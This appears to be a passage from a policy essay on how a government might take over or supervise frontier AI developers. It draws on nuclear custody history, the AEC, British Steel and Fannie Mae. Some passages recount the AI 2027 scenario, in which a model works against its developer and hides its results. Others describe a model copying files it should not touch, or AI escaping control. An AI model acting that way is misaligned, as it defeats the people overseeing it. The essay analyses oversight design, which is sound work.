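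President Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and on December 20, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement. It proposed a commission of full-time civilians who would also hold the finished weapons. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected that security was too weak, the military had too small a role, and civilians would have custody of the bombs. He also thought more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

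The House wanted one military member on the commission, but the Senate refused and the House backed down, Time reported. The armed forces instead got a Military Liaison Committee, which would keep them and the commission informed of each other's work. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who proposed it, did not want "a single closed door" between the commission and the committee. An officer would also head the commission's weapons division. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. He would choose the five commissioners, with the Senate's consent.

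The scientists had won civilian control but lost on secrecy. The Act made information about atomic weapons and nuclear materials secret by default, and it allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to injure the United States. The civilian commission was not especially brave in defending scientists, either. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield* that Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained in 1948 that the commission was afraid of upsetting conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. Researchers who prefer a civilian AI project because they expect more freedom should therefore look at its secrecy rules as well as who runs it.

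### The commission takes over

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the atomic programme from the army on January 1, 1947, with David Lilienthal as its first chairman. It inherited about 38,000 contractor employees and fewer than 6,000 soldiers and government workers, so most people in the programme kept the same employer. This made the handover much easier than if the army had employed everyone directly.

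The stockpile was in worse condition than the organisation. On April 3 Lilienthal and his colleagues told Truman in person that it held about 13 weapons, a number they had left blank in their written report. None was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Many of the people with that skill had left after the war. Although the government owned all the bomb parts, designs and factories, it could not have used an atomic bomb for weeks.

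### How the armed forces got the bombs

The Act let the president direct the AEC "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The military began asking for them almost at once, arguing that soldiers could not rely on a weapon they had never handled and that dividing control of the bomb between two organisations would cause confusion in an emergency. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. That was a fair point in 1948, but soldiers could learn to maintain them, so the objection could only delay a transfer.

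On July 21, 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked Truman to give the military custody of the whole atomic stockpile. Lilienthal answered that custody was a matter of principle as well as technique. Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington compared the military to salesmen who learn from customers how to improve a product, a comparison that was poorly received. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," Truman said, according to Lilienthal's diary, quoted in Wellerstein (2025). He turned Forrestal down within two days. *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), a record of the meeting from the National Security Archive, adds that Truman considered the use of the bomb his own responsibility and intended to keep that responsibility.

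Nobody had yet written down who could order an atomic attack. In May, Royall, by then secretary of the army, had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might give the order themselves. An official policy paper reserved the decision for the president only in September 1948. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to the bomb in those years could have been disastrous. This is speculation, but custody matters more while the rules on use are unsettled, as they are now for superintelligence.

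Civilian custody was already weak by 1950. At one storage site, code-named Baker, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the bombs because the AEC lacked the staff to do so. In June 1950 Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training. After the Korean War began that month, he let it keep more of these assemblies in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers.

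The military received its first complete weapons in 1951. Truman approved the transfer before telling the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, about it on April 6. The air force took the bombs to Guam in June. Exclusive civilian custody had lasted about four and a half years.

President Eisenhower transferred many more weapons to the military, but in 1955 he kept the most powerful ones, above 600 kilotons, in AEC custody even when they were on military bases and ships, so the AEC had to send civilian custodians to sea. The Pentagon objected that a civilian on board, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. From 1956 the AEC appointed the ships' own commanding officers as its custodians, and it soon did the same at bases, which formally kept the bombs in civilian custody.

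In 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of every weapon stationed with its forces, about 82 percent of the stockpile. The AEC proposed giving up custody of the rest in 1966, since this would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967.

Wellerstein gives three connected reasons for the change. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and the Cold War grew more dangerous, so speed mattered more. Later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal had. Newer bombs had sealed cores, which made it harder for civilians to hold the nuclear part separately. Wellerstein doubts that technology forced the outcome, because engineers could have designed weapons for divided custody if presidents had cared enough about it. But the pressure for speed was extreme. According to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, the air force's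 bomber command planned on 45 days to go to war in the late 1940s and 15 minutes by the early 1960s.

An AI system that defends computer networks might have to act within seconds, so the armed forces would have a good argument for holding it from the start. Civilian custody of such a system could end much sooner than it did for the bomb, especially if the law let a president transfer the weights to the military without asking Congress.

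Civilians kept some control over nuclear weapons after the military took custody of them. The military still needed the president's authority, given directly or in advance, to use the weapons (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Engineers later added coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. But Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some situations, so the decision did not always rest with the president alone.

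Civilians have controlled the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons for about eighty years, but they kept custody of the finished bombs for no more than twenty. The AEC's weapons work passed to a new energy agency in the mid-1970s and then to the Department of Energy, which still has it. If AI followed the same course, a civilian agency might keep training the models long after the military had its own copies.

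### How well the comparison holds

In July 1945 an army general signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test bomb. A receipt made sense because the scientists no longer had the plutonium once the army took it. A civilian agency could give the armed forces a copy of a model's weights and keep its own, which makes sharing easier and recall much harder. Truman could have ordered the bombs back from Guam and counted them, but nobody can do that with copies of a file. A civilian agency would therefore need to be more careful about handing over the first copy than the AEC was about handing over the first bomb.

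Plutonium also gave the government a monopoly for a while, because anyone else who wanted a bomb had to build enormous plants. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up, with help from spies. For AI, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that freely available and Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading American ones. Many of the free models run on private servers, and the smaller ones run on a laptop. Seizing the best American weights would give the government a lead of months, which it could keep only by continuing to train new models. Advanced chips are more like plutonium because few factories can make them, but companies already own millions and use them for ordinary business.

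The comparison is weakest on ownership. By 1946 the government had spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and owned the results, so Congress only had to move them from one agency to another, with no shareholders to compensate. AI companies have private investors, so under a law modelled on the 1946 Act, the government would first have to acquire whatever a commission was meant to run. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, concludes that the comparison with nuclear fission "breaks down rather quickly", though he thinks some institutions that survive from the Manhattan Project could still help with AI.

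There were also no nuclear power stations in 1946, so a state monopoly took nothing away from the public. In 1954, once civilian uses looked practical, Congress ended the monopoly and let private firms into the industry under the AEC's supervision. The National Interest (2025) credits that framework with American leadership in commercial and military nuclear technology. More than a billion people already use AI, so an AI commission would face pressure from the start to let companies back in.

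The AEC also had two jobs that came into conflict, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics came to believe that it was too lenient with an industry it wanted to succeed. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An agency that both built superintelligence and judged its safety would have the same conflict, with much more at stake.

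### Proposals for a civilian AI agency

Charles Jennings, a former technology executive, wants a "Humane AI Commission" loosely modelled on the AEC. In a 2023 essay, he called on the United States to nationalize key parts of AI, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*. According to *To whom does the world belong* (2024), the model is attractive because the AEC owned the essential technology and left most of the work to contractors, while being fairly well insulated from daily politics. That account says the military held the finished bombs, but this was not true in the AEC's first years, when civilian control was strongest.

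An opinion article in The Hill objects that a new AEC would repeat mistakes that stifled innovation. A longer extract quoted by OODA Loop calls the commission a "cautionary tale against nationalization" and favours market-driven experiments. The AEC did put bombs first, and America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station opened only in 1957. But state programmes in the Soviet Union and Britain had already supplied nuclear electricity to their grids, in 1954 and 1956, so government ownership can't fully explain the American delay. Military priorities seem to have mattered more, and a civilian AI agency in an arms race would probably have military priorities too.

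A harder problem for Jennings is who would control the commission. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, fears what nationalization would mean under leaders such as Donald Trump or Vladimir Putin. Congress tried to limit this kind of danger in the 1946 Act by letting the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have similar protection, yet Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025 without giving a reason. Such protection might not insulate a new commission from a president who chose to ignore it.

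Schneier and Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies failed in the financial markets. Under their plan, each company's research and product development would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and its data centres would become public utilities, perhaps owned locally or regionally. Staff would get civil-service pay and could leave if they wanted more. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

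The pay rule is the weakest part of the plan, because the government would be acquiring the companies largely for their staff. Schneier and Sanders assume that a crash would leave few rivals able to pay much more. That might be true in the United States, but *The national security case for public AI* raises the possibility that AI development would move to countries with lighter rules. Schneier and Sanders also didn't design their plan for dangerous systems. They regard human-level general AI as a fanciful goal, and they want public models to be open and transparent. A government that had taken over the industry for fear of superintelligence would want its most capable models to be closed and secret.

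In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies without paying their owners. But the Act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution requires compensation. Even The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, which argues that the president has broad emergency powers over AI, distinguishes those powers from the kind of outright nationalization that the Supreme Court stopped in the steel case. Ackerman also worries about AI companies' deep involvement with the security services, and seizing the companies under a defence law could increase that involvement.

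The constitutional requirement might cost less than Ackerman fears if the companies collapsed, as Schneier and Sanders think they might, because the government could then buy them cheaply and legally. But if the companies were close to building superintelligence, investors would probably value them at trillions of dollars, and the government would have to pay the most when it had the strongest reason to take over.

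## Leaving the companies to run the project under supervision

A government that has taken over frontier AI can leave the companies to do the work and give its own officials final authority. This arrangement, supervised company operation, gives the government more control than ordinary regulation, which lets companies make their own daily decisions as long as they follow rules written in advance. It also gives the government more control than a contract does, because a supplier can refuse a contract, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon proposed new terms in February 2026.

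A company is under supervision if an official can overrule its managers on a particular decision today. For example, the official could cancel a training run on the morning it was due to start, without having to prove that the company broke a rule. The power to threaten to take the government's business elsewhere is not enough. A company can also be under supervision for some decisions but not others. For eighteen days in June 2026, US officials overruled Anthropic on who could use two of its models, but they did not stop it from training new ones.

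### Committees and resident officials

*AI 2027* (2025), an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes supervision by a joint committee. The US government gains control of OpenBrain, a fictional developer, in stages, starting with a defence contract that requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. Most employees get clearance quickly, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people worried about AI safety lose their jobs or influence, the last group because they might become whistleblowers.

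In October 2027 a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The White House expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest. (How much power such an executive keeps is a separate question.)

The committee must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Worried researchers present their evidence, and their colleagues reply that it is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would let work go on at almost full speed. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, and shuts Agent-4 down when the researchers find that it has been hiding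 its results. In the other, development continues.

The vote would have been a tie if one member of the majority had switched sides, so the split of seats between company leaders and officials matters a great deal. *AI 2027* does not specify the split at this stage. If company leaders held six of the ten seats, they could outvote the officials, and the committee would fail the test for supervision. Later in the scenario, the committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the models should behave. If that means every member must agree, officials can block a change but cannot impose one. A cleverer rule lets all members read the logs of all conversations with the models, so that nobody can secretly use a superintelligence to plot against the others.

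Resident officials with a veto would be quicker than a committee because they would work inside the company and could stop certain actions on the spot, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to the internet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps inspectors at American nuclear power plants, although they report problems to the commission and do not run the plant. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. An inspector at an AI company would probably need more personal authority, because a model could do harm before the inspector's superiors could meet.

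Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for models. A separate team would monitor risks, and both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A government could also let a resident official stop the work and leave the board to decide whether it resumes.

### Contractor-run laboratories and special shares

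In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment and hires an outside organisation to employ the staff and manage the work. This arrangement continued after the Manhattan Project, and contractors now run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The department sets the programme, keeps officials nearby and repays the contractor's costs, usually with a fee. AT&T ran the Sandia weapons laboratory from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit. Federal law also protects these contractors from most of the cost of a nuclear accident, since few would accept the work otherwise.

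The main advantage is that the government can replace the managers and keep the staff. In 2006, after a series of security problems, a new consortium took over Los Alamos from the University of California, and most employees moved to the new payroll. One of those problems shows how little anyone may know about a secret laboratory. In July 2004 the director stopped almost all work because two classified disks seemed to be missing. The shutdown cost well over $100 million, and investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. An AI laboratory would have much more to keep track of. Under this arrangement, the government would also first have to buy the weights and chips.

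A special share, or golden share, is cheaper. It requires the company to get the government's consent for certain decisions, which for an AI developer might include publishing weights, moving them abroad or training above a certain size. The Trump administration has used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The weakness is that officials may hear about a decision only when the company asks for permission, and the company won't ask about a training run that it judges to be just below the limit.

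Special shares and state stakes may also rest on weak law. Sandler argues in *State Capitalism in America* that most of the US government's recent investments lack a sound basis in the law on public spending. MP Materials, a rare-earths company in which the Defense Department invested, warned its shareholders that the deal might be challenged or undone. A safety veto should therefore not depend on an agreement that a court could cancel.

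### One company, or an alliance

A government could also merge the developers and supervise the combined project. In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five trailing companies' projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. The other chief executives accept this in return for a place in the merged project. The law probably gives a president less power than that, but the bargain is plausible because a company that expects to lose its chips anyway may prefer to have a role in the project.

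Belfield (2024) proposes an international version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would form a public-private partnership to train frontier models together. The US government would make the final decisions, but allies and companies would have a right to be consulted and could withdraw. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies, and the partners would share the cost. Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft that the United States developed with its allies through one main contractor and many smaller ones.

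The partnership would start with a pilot, in which its members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster and train one frontier model, assessing the risks thoroughly before and during training. Users would reach the model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country would receive a copy and run it under monitoring. If the pilot succeeded, the members would build a larger cluster and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would do this without banning anyone, by having chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively. Private companies would get those chips after the partnership had moved on to better ones.

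Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the right to withdraw looks weaker than they imply. Once the partnership buys all the best chips, a company that leaves can no longer train a frontier model, so its threat to leave weakens as the project succeeds. The cost argument has also weakened, because Belfield expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars to be beyond almost any company, but Anthropic alone has reportedly committed more than $500 billion to infrastructure.

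The table compares typical versions of the five designs.

| Design | Who decides | Who learns of a problem first | Who pays | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | Executives and officials, by vote | Company staff | Company, with help from state contracts | Company, unless the contract shifts the risk |
| Resident officials with a veto | Company proposes; officials can block | Company staff, with officials close behind | Company; state pays the officials | Company, which will cite the official's approval |
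| Contractor-operated laboratory | State sets the work; contractor manages it | Contractor | State | Contractor, with state protection for some accidents |
| Special share | Company, except on listed decisions | Company management | Company | Company |
| Merged company or allied partnership | Officials and executives together, or Washington after consultation | Project staff | Investors and one or more governments | Whoever the founding agreement names |

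In every design, somebody employed by the company or contractor learns of a problem before the government does.

### Wartime plants

The US government seized private plants, mines and railways roughly 50 to 60 times between 1941 and 1946, depending on whether a whole industry counts as one seizure. Most seizures followed strikes, and the managers usually stayed. Typically an officer arrived with an order from the president, took formal possession and asked the managers to carry on. When the government took over the coal mines in May 1943, it appointed the owners' executives to manage them for the United States. The army held the railways for about three weeks that winter, and railway managers kept the trains running.

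These managers had little reason to resist, because a seizure usually sent strikers back to work. Seizures went differently when the employer defied the government. Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to obey a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract. The government seized the company's Chicago premises in April 1944, and when Avery would not leave his office, two soldiers carried him out. The government returned the premises on May 9.

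Avery still refused to comply with the board. On December 28 the army seized Montgomery Ward properties in seven cities, and this time Avery stayed in his office while his executives declined to cooperate. In January 1945 a federal judge ruled that the president had no authority to seize a retailer. An appeals court reversed that ruling in June. The army left in October, after the war had ended and before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

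For AI, the cause of the takeover may therefore matter as much as its design. Executives who have asked for government help, as several did in 2026, would probably cooperate with officials who slowed everyone equally. An executive who thought the government was wrecking the company might behave like Avery, and would be harder to replace than Avery was, because the army could find other people who knew how to run a shop.

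### British Steel

Britain recently took control of a company without taking any of its shares. British Steel runs the country's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in northern England, and belonged to the Chinese group Jingye. In March 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day, turned down a £500 million government offer and prepared to close the furnaces, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). On March 28 officials told ministers that they could find no affordable way to save steelmaking there. Three days later they learned that the site was running out of raw materials, without which the furnaces would cool and be expensive and difficult to restart.

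The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025, which Parliament passed in one day on Saturday, April 12, easily meets the test for supervision. The Act lets a minister tell a steel company how to use its equipment, whom to appoint and how to carry out management functions. Directors who disobey without a reasonable excuse face up to two years in prison. If the minister thinks the company might disobey, the minister can do anything the company could do, and the action legally counts as the company's own.

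Officials and their advisers from the accounting firm EY were on the site that evening. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the premises and the company's accounts, and within two days British Steel had an interim chief executive. On April 22 the company announced that both furnaces would keep running. On April 25 the site was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, and the next ship did not arrive until April 30.

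By the end of January 2026 the government had issued 17 instructions. The permanent workforce had grown from 3,683 to 4,052, and some former workers were returning. But production had missed its target almost every week, partly because of old equipment. The government had spent £377 million in less than ten months, with no set budget, no repayment schedule and no clear plan for ending its involvement.

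Ministers had promised to repeal the law as quickly as possible, and officials had hoped to settle the company's future by the end of July 2025. Instead the government nationalised British Steel on July 16, 2026, as The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026) reported. An independent valuer must now decide whether Jingye is due any compensation, according to DW. Jingye complained in a statement carried by AAP that it had lost all rights of control in April 2025 and that the government had refused reasonable compensation because British Steel had "no value". The Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) found in September that the company was still costing £1.3 million a day and that the government had no credible plan to make it cover its costs.

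The intervention worked as a rescue, but it is less encouraging as a model for AI. Steelmaking is an old process, and an official with no training can count the days of iron ore left. The government and the workers also both wanted the furnaces to keep running, whereas an AI supervisor might have to tell people to stop the work they care about most. The British law would not have covered such an order, because it allows directions only to secure the "continued and safe use" of the equipment.

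### China's indirect control

China relies more on controlling what AI companies need. State-owned firms are building large computing platforms, and the government plans to buy and lease computing services, evaluate models and manage risks throughout a model's life. The Cairo Review calls this a "strategic exoskeleton" around private companies. Officials who influence a company's access to chips, customers and licences will rarely need to cancel a training run, because the company will try not to plan one they dislike.

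The Cairo Review expects Beijing to tighten its control if an indispensable company resists guidance, a model causes a serious security or political incident, or a crisis breaks out over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might also act if an American developer crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese companies moved their training to computers abroad. Even then, they would probably start with stricter licences, more party officials inside the companies and direct instructions, leaving formal seizure until last.

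Supervising the companies preserves competition, which the government needs because it wants talented engineers to keep starting companies and trying different approaches. It also lets officials compare what one company tells them with what its rivals can do. The risk, on the same account, is that controls accumulate until they drive researchers away, as a seizure might. Indirect control also works poorly in an emergency. Even a company that wants to please the government has to guess what the government wants, and if a model is escaping from its test environment, somebody needs to give a clear order.

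### The case for supervision

The case for supervising the companies depends on whether the staff stay, the work continues, and the government really has the final word and can undo the arrangement later.

Staff are more likely to stay with their own employer than to join the armed forces, because they keep their colleagues, their pay and usually their shares. But strict security would drive some of them away whoever was in charge. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment badly, and mentions questions about sex and drugs, and permission slips for foreign conferences. In the earlier example of 200 key researchers, 145 remained after the security checks and 109 were willing to work for the military. Under supervision with the same checks, perhaps only one in twenty of the 145 would refuse, leaving about 138, or 29 more than would work for the military. These figures are guesses, and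 supervision would still lose the 55 people removed by the checks.

The companies would probably continue their work under supervision. Customers could keep using approved models, and their payments would help buy chips that Congress would otherwise have to fund. Whether continuing the work is a benefit depends on why the government took over. Someone who thinks the next model could cause a loss of control would object that the same people were still doing the same dangerous research, with an extra approval step.

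It is harder to make sure that officials have the final word. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 eventually makes a year's worth of progress on training methods every week. British Steel's steering committee meets every two weeks, and a committee on that schedule would face two years of progress at each meeting. Officials could require that nothing above a set level of risk start without their approval, though the company would constantly complain about the wait. Officials also have to use the power they have. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks.

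The evidence on whether governments give up temporary control of companies is mixed. The wartime plants went back to their owners, often within weeks, because each seizure had a clear end point, such as the settlement of a strike. The intervention in British Steel had no such end point, and the government moved from temporary control to full ownership after fifteen months. Supervision of AI looks more like the British Steel case, since nobody knows when superintelligence will stop being dangerous.

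### Depending on the people you supervise

Officials can overrule only what they know about, and most of what they know will come from the company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. A flight-control system then forced down the noses of two of the aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about that system. At British Steel, the government had all the formal power it wanted, but EY still relied on company data for its reports on stocks and production.

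AI makes supervision even harder because the company's own staff may not understand what a model is doing. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers can barely follow Agent-4's work by September 2027, so an official who questions them learns only what they have worked out.

A government that knows less than the company it supervises can employ its own testers, give them the weights and let them read internal logs without asking. It can keep at least two companies at the frontier and have each check the other's claims. It can also protect employees who report problems, unlike in *AI 2027*, where the people most worried about safety are dismissed. Officials would still know less than the company, but they don't need to know as much if they refuse permission whenever the evidence is poor.

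### Profit and blame

A supervised company still has shareholders, and much of its employees' pay comes in shares. A manager who gets richer when a model goes on sale has a reason to describe its test results favourably. The government could pay companies a fixed fee for frontier work, as it does at some national laboratories, so that nobody earned more by rushing. Belfield objects that companies will be willing partners only if they can profit from frontier AI, and that investors will otherwise stop funding it. A reasonable compromise might be to let companies earn money from older, well-tested models and pay them a flat rate for work on new ones. They would still want the new models to become sellable, but would gain less from selling them a few months early.

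Shared control also makes it harder to say who is at fault. Suppose officials approve a model and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital. The company will say that the government approved the model, and the government will say that it relied on the company's tests. Britain's steel law partly removes blame, because nobody can sue a person for obeying a minister's direction. The minister may pay compensation for the resulting losses but does not have to. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* adds that the Act gives ministers powers they can use without parliamentary scrutiny.

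Written orders would make it easier to decide who is liable for harm. The British directions must be in writing, and an AI law could require the same of approvals, with a record of the evidence the official had seen. It could make the state liable for harm that followed from its own orders, and the company liable if it had hidden something. Courts would still have difficult cases, but fewer than if a committee had agreed to everything orally.

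### When officials want the project to succeed

Alfred Kahn, the economist who helped deregulate American airlines, wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to protect the companies in it, learning "to identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies" (quoted by the R Street Institute). This can happen without bribery, because officials who have told the public that they are in charge will find it embarrassing to announce that the project is unsafe.

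British Steel is a small example. While paying to keep the company alive, the government raised tariffs on imported steel to help British producers. When the Public Accounts Committee asked whether this might put small manufacturers out of business, the government said it was "afraid that may well be the case". The tariffs helped other steelmakers too, so they were not simply a favour to British Steel, but a government with no steelworks to support might have worried more about the manufacturers. Sandler fears that a state-backed champion would also try to suppress its domestic rivals, and that officials with inside information could enrich themselves.

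The usual remedy is to put the people who run a project and the people who judge it in separate agencies, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974. Inspectors can also rotate between sites before they become too friendly with the staff. Both measures help, but the two agencies still answer to a president who may badly want the project to win.

### Thierer's argument against all partnerships

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects every form of state ownership or partnership in AI, including small stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks they all wrongly assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, he argues. In a competitive market, many companies try different ideas, and their successes and failures show which ones work. Some of today's leading AI firms were almost unknown a few years ago. Once officials help run the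 industry, they have to choose which companies and methods to support. Companies then put their effort into pleasing officials, and the established ones use their connections to keep newcomers out.

Thierer also fears for free speech. A government that can tell an AI company what to build can pressure it to change its models' answers about politics. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, has already threatened stations over their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer would deal with the dangers of AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

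The argument about competition is strong against merging the companies into one but weaker against supervising several. Belfield concedes that a single project would reduce innovation and diversity, but replies that the cost of training has already left only four or five companies able to compete at the frontier. Kahn's success also supports Thierer less than it appears to, because Congress abolished the board that controlled airline routes and fares but kept federal safety regulation. Few passengers would want airline safety left to trial and error, which works when people survive a failure and can correct it. Someone who thinks superintelligence could permanently escape human control will not accept trial and error for the most dangerous training runs, though it may be fine for almost everything else AI companies do.

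Thierer's warning about speech is harder to answer, because supervisors who can block a model for safety reasons can invent a safety reason. A law could limit them to decisions about training, security and dangerous capabilities, and forbid them from giving orders about political content. Courts could enforce that limit against written orders, but probably not when an official phones an executive who needs that official's approval for the next training run.

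## When chief executives keep their titles but not their decisions

A government that supervises an AI company can dismiss its chief executive, leave them with real authority, or keep them as a figurehead. A chief executive is a figurehead if they keep the title and the public role but can't make or block the main decisions, and don't control what the real decision-makers know. People tend to forget the last condition, which often matters most.

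Two kinds of executive look like figureheads but still have real power. The first carries out state policy but decides how to do it. Officials might ask for a model by June that can find flaws in power-grid software, and leave the chief executive to choose the method and the team. They could overrule those choices, but until they do, the chief executive is making decisions that matter. The second has a veto. No training run can start without this executive's signature, though they cannot start one alone, so they can stop a project they think is unsafe or delay it to get something else they want.

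US foreign investment rules define control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" (eCFR, *§ 800.208 Control*). By that definition, a government with that power controls a company even if its officials never overrule anyone. The company's chief executive is not necessarily a figurehead, because officials may let someone they trust keep making the decisions for years.

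### A test with six decisions

Applying the idea of decision rights to a chief executive means asking who can make each of six decisions alone, who can block it, and who first learns the facts that bear on it. The six decisions are starting a training run, releasing a model, granting access to the weights, dismissing the head of safety, moving compute from one project to another, and shutting a model down. Dismissing the head of safety is on the list because that person is likely to raise the alarm. Moving compute is there because a manager can deprive safety research of computing power without cancelling anything.

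Larkfield is an invented company whose chief executive is called Lind. The government takes over and appoints an administrator, Cole, who has twenty staff on site. Lind keeps the title, the office and the television interviews.

| Decision | Who can decide alone | Who can block | Who learns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Cole | State testing agency | Cole's staff, who see every job on the cluster |
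| Release a model | Cole | State testing agency | The agency, which tests the model |
| Grant access to weights | Cole | Nobody | Cole's staff, who receive the requests |
| Dismiss the head of safety | Cole | Nobody | Cole, who meets the head of safety every day |
| Move compute | Cole | Nobody | Cole's staff, who see every job on the cluster |
| Shut a model down | Cole | Nobody | The safety team, which phones Cole at once |

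Lind appears nowhere in the table and is a figurehead. But after three months, the engineers complain that they have to report everything twice. Cole agrees that the engineers and the safety team will report only to Lind's office, and that Lind will send a summary every Friday. Cole can still order or stop anything.

Only the last column of the table has changed, but Lind is running the company again and can settle most questions before Cole hears about them. When the researchers propose eight training runs, Lind mentions only two in the summary and calls one of them wasteful, so Cole approves the other. One Monday the safety team finds a model copying files it has no reason to touch. Cole could shut the model down within a minute but doesn't hear of the problem until Friday, so Lind decides to keep it running for those four days. When the head of safety objects, Lind tells Cole that the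 head of safety is impossible to work with, and Cole signs the dismissal.

Cole's record of approvals would not reveal this, because 40 approvals out of 40 could mean either that Lind is making the decisions or that Lind has learned to propose only what Cole wants. Knowing what happened to the proposals Cole never saw would be more useful. Cole could ask for all the raw reports again, but twenty people who receive thousands of pages a week will soon rely on Lind's summary anyway. Picking a few reports at random each week and comparing them with what Lind wrote might work better.

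### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US government has run two large private companies in roughly this way since 2008. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them for investors and guarantee the payments. By that September they had $5.4 trillion in debt and guaranteed securities outstanding, and falling house prices were depleting their capital. On September 6, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) placed them in conservatorship with the consent of both boards. In this legal process, an agency takes over a troubled company to restore its finances, and the shareholders keep their shares.

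Lockhart (2008) said in *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart at News Conference Announcing Conservatorship* that the agency would "assume the power of the Board and management". He replaced both chief executives but asked them to stay for the handover. Their successors agreed to encourage the other managers and staff to remain, and the companies opened as normal on Monday morning. The government had kept the organisation and replaced its leaders, which is nearly the opposite of keeping a figurehead.

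FHFA then handed some powers back. FHFA's *Conservatorship* describes the companies as continuing to operate as business corporations, although the agency has "ultimate authority" over everything they do. According to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, the directors owe their legal duties only to the agency, not to the company or its shareholders. Fannie Mae needs the agency's decision before it sets its annual budget, raises its risk limits, replaces its outside auditor or makes a change likely to increase its main risks significantly. For some other large changes, it only has to notify the agency, which can then take over the decision. FHFA can change its instructions to the company at any time.

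Fannie Mae's chief executive has discretion in ordinary business, but on the largest questions can only make proposals and cannot stop the agency from doing something else.

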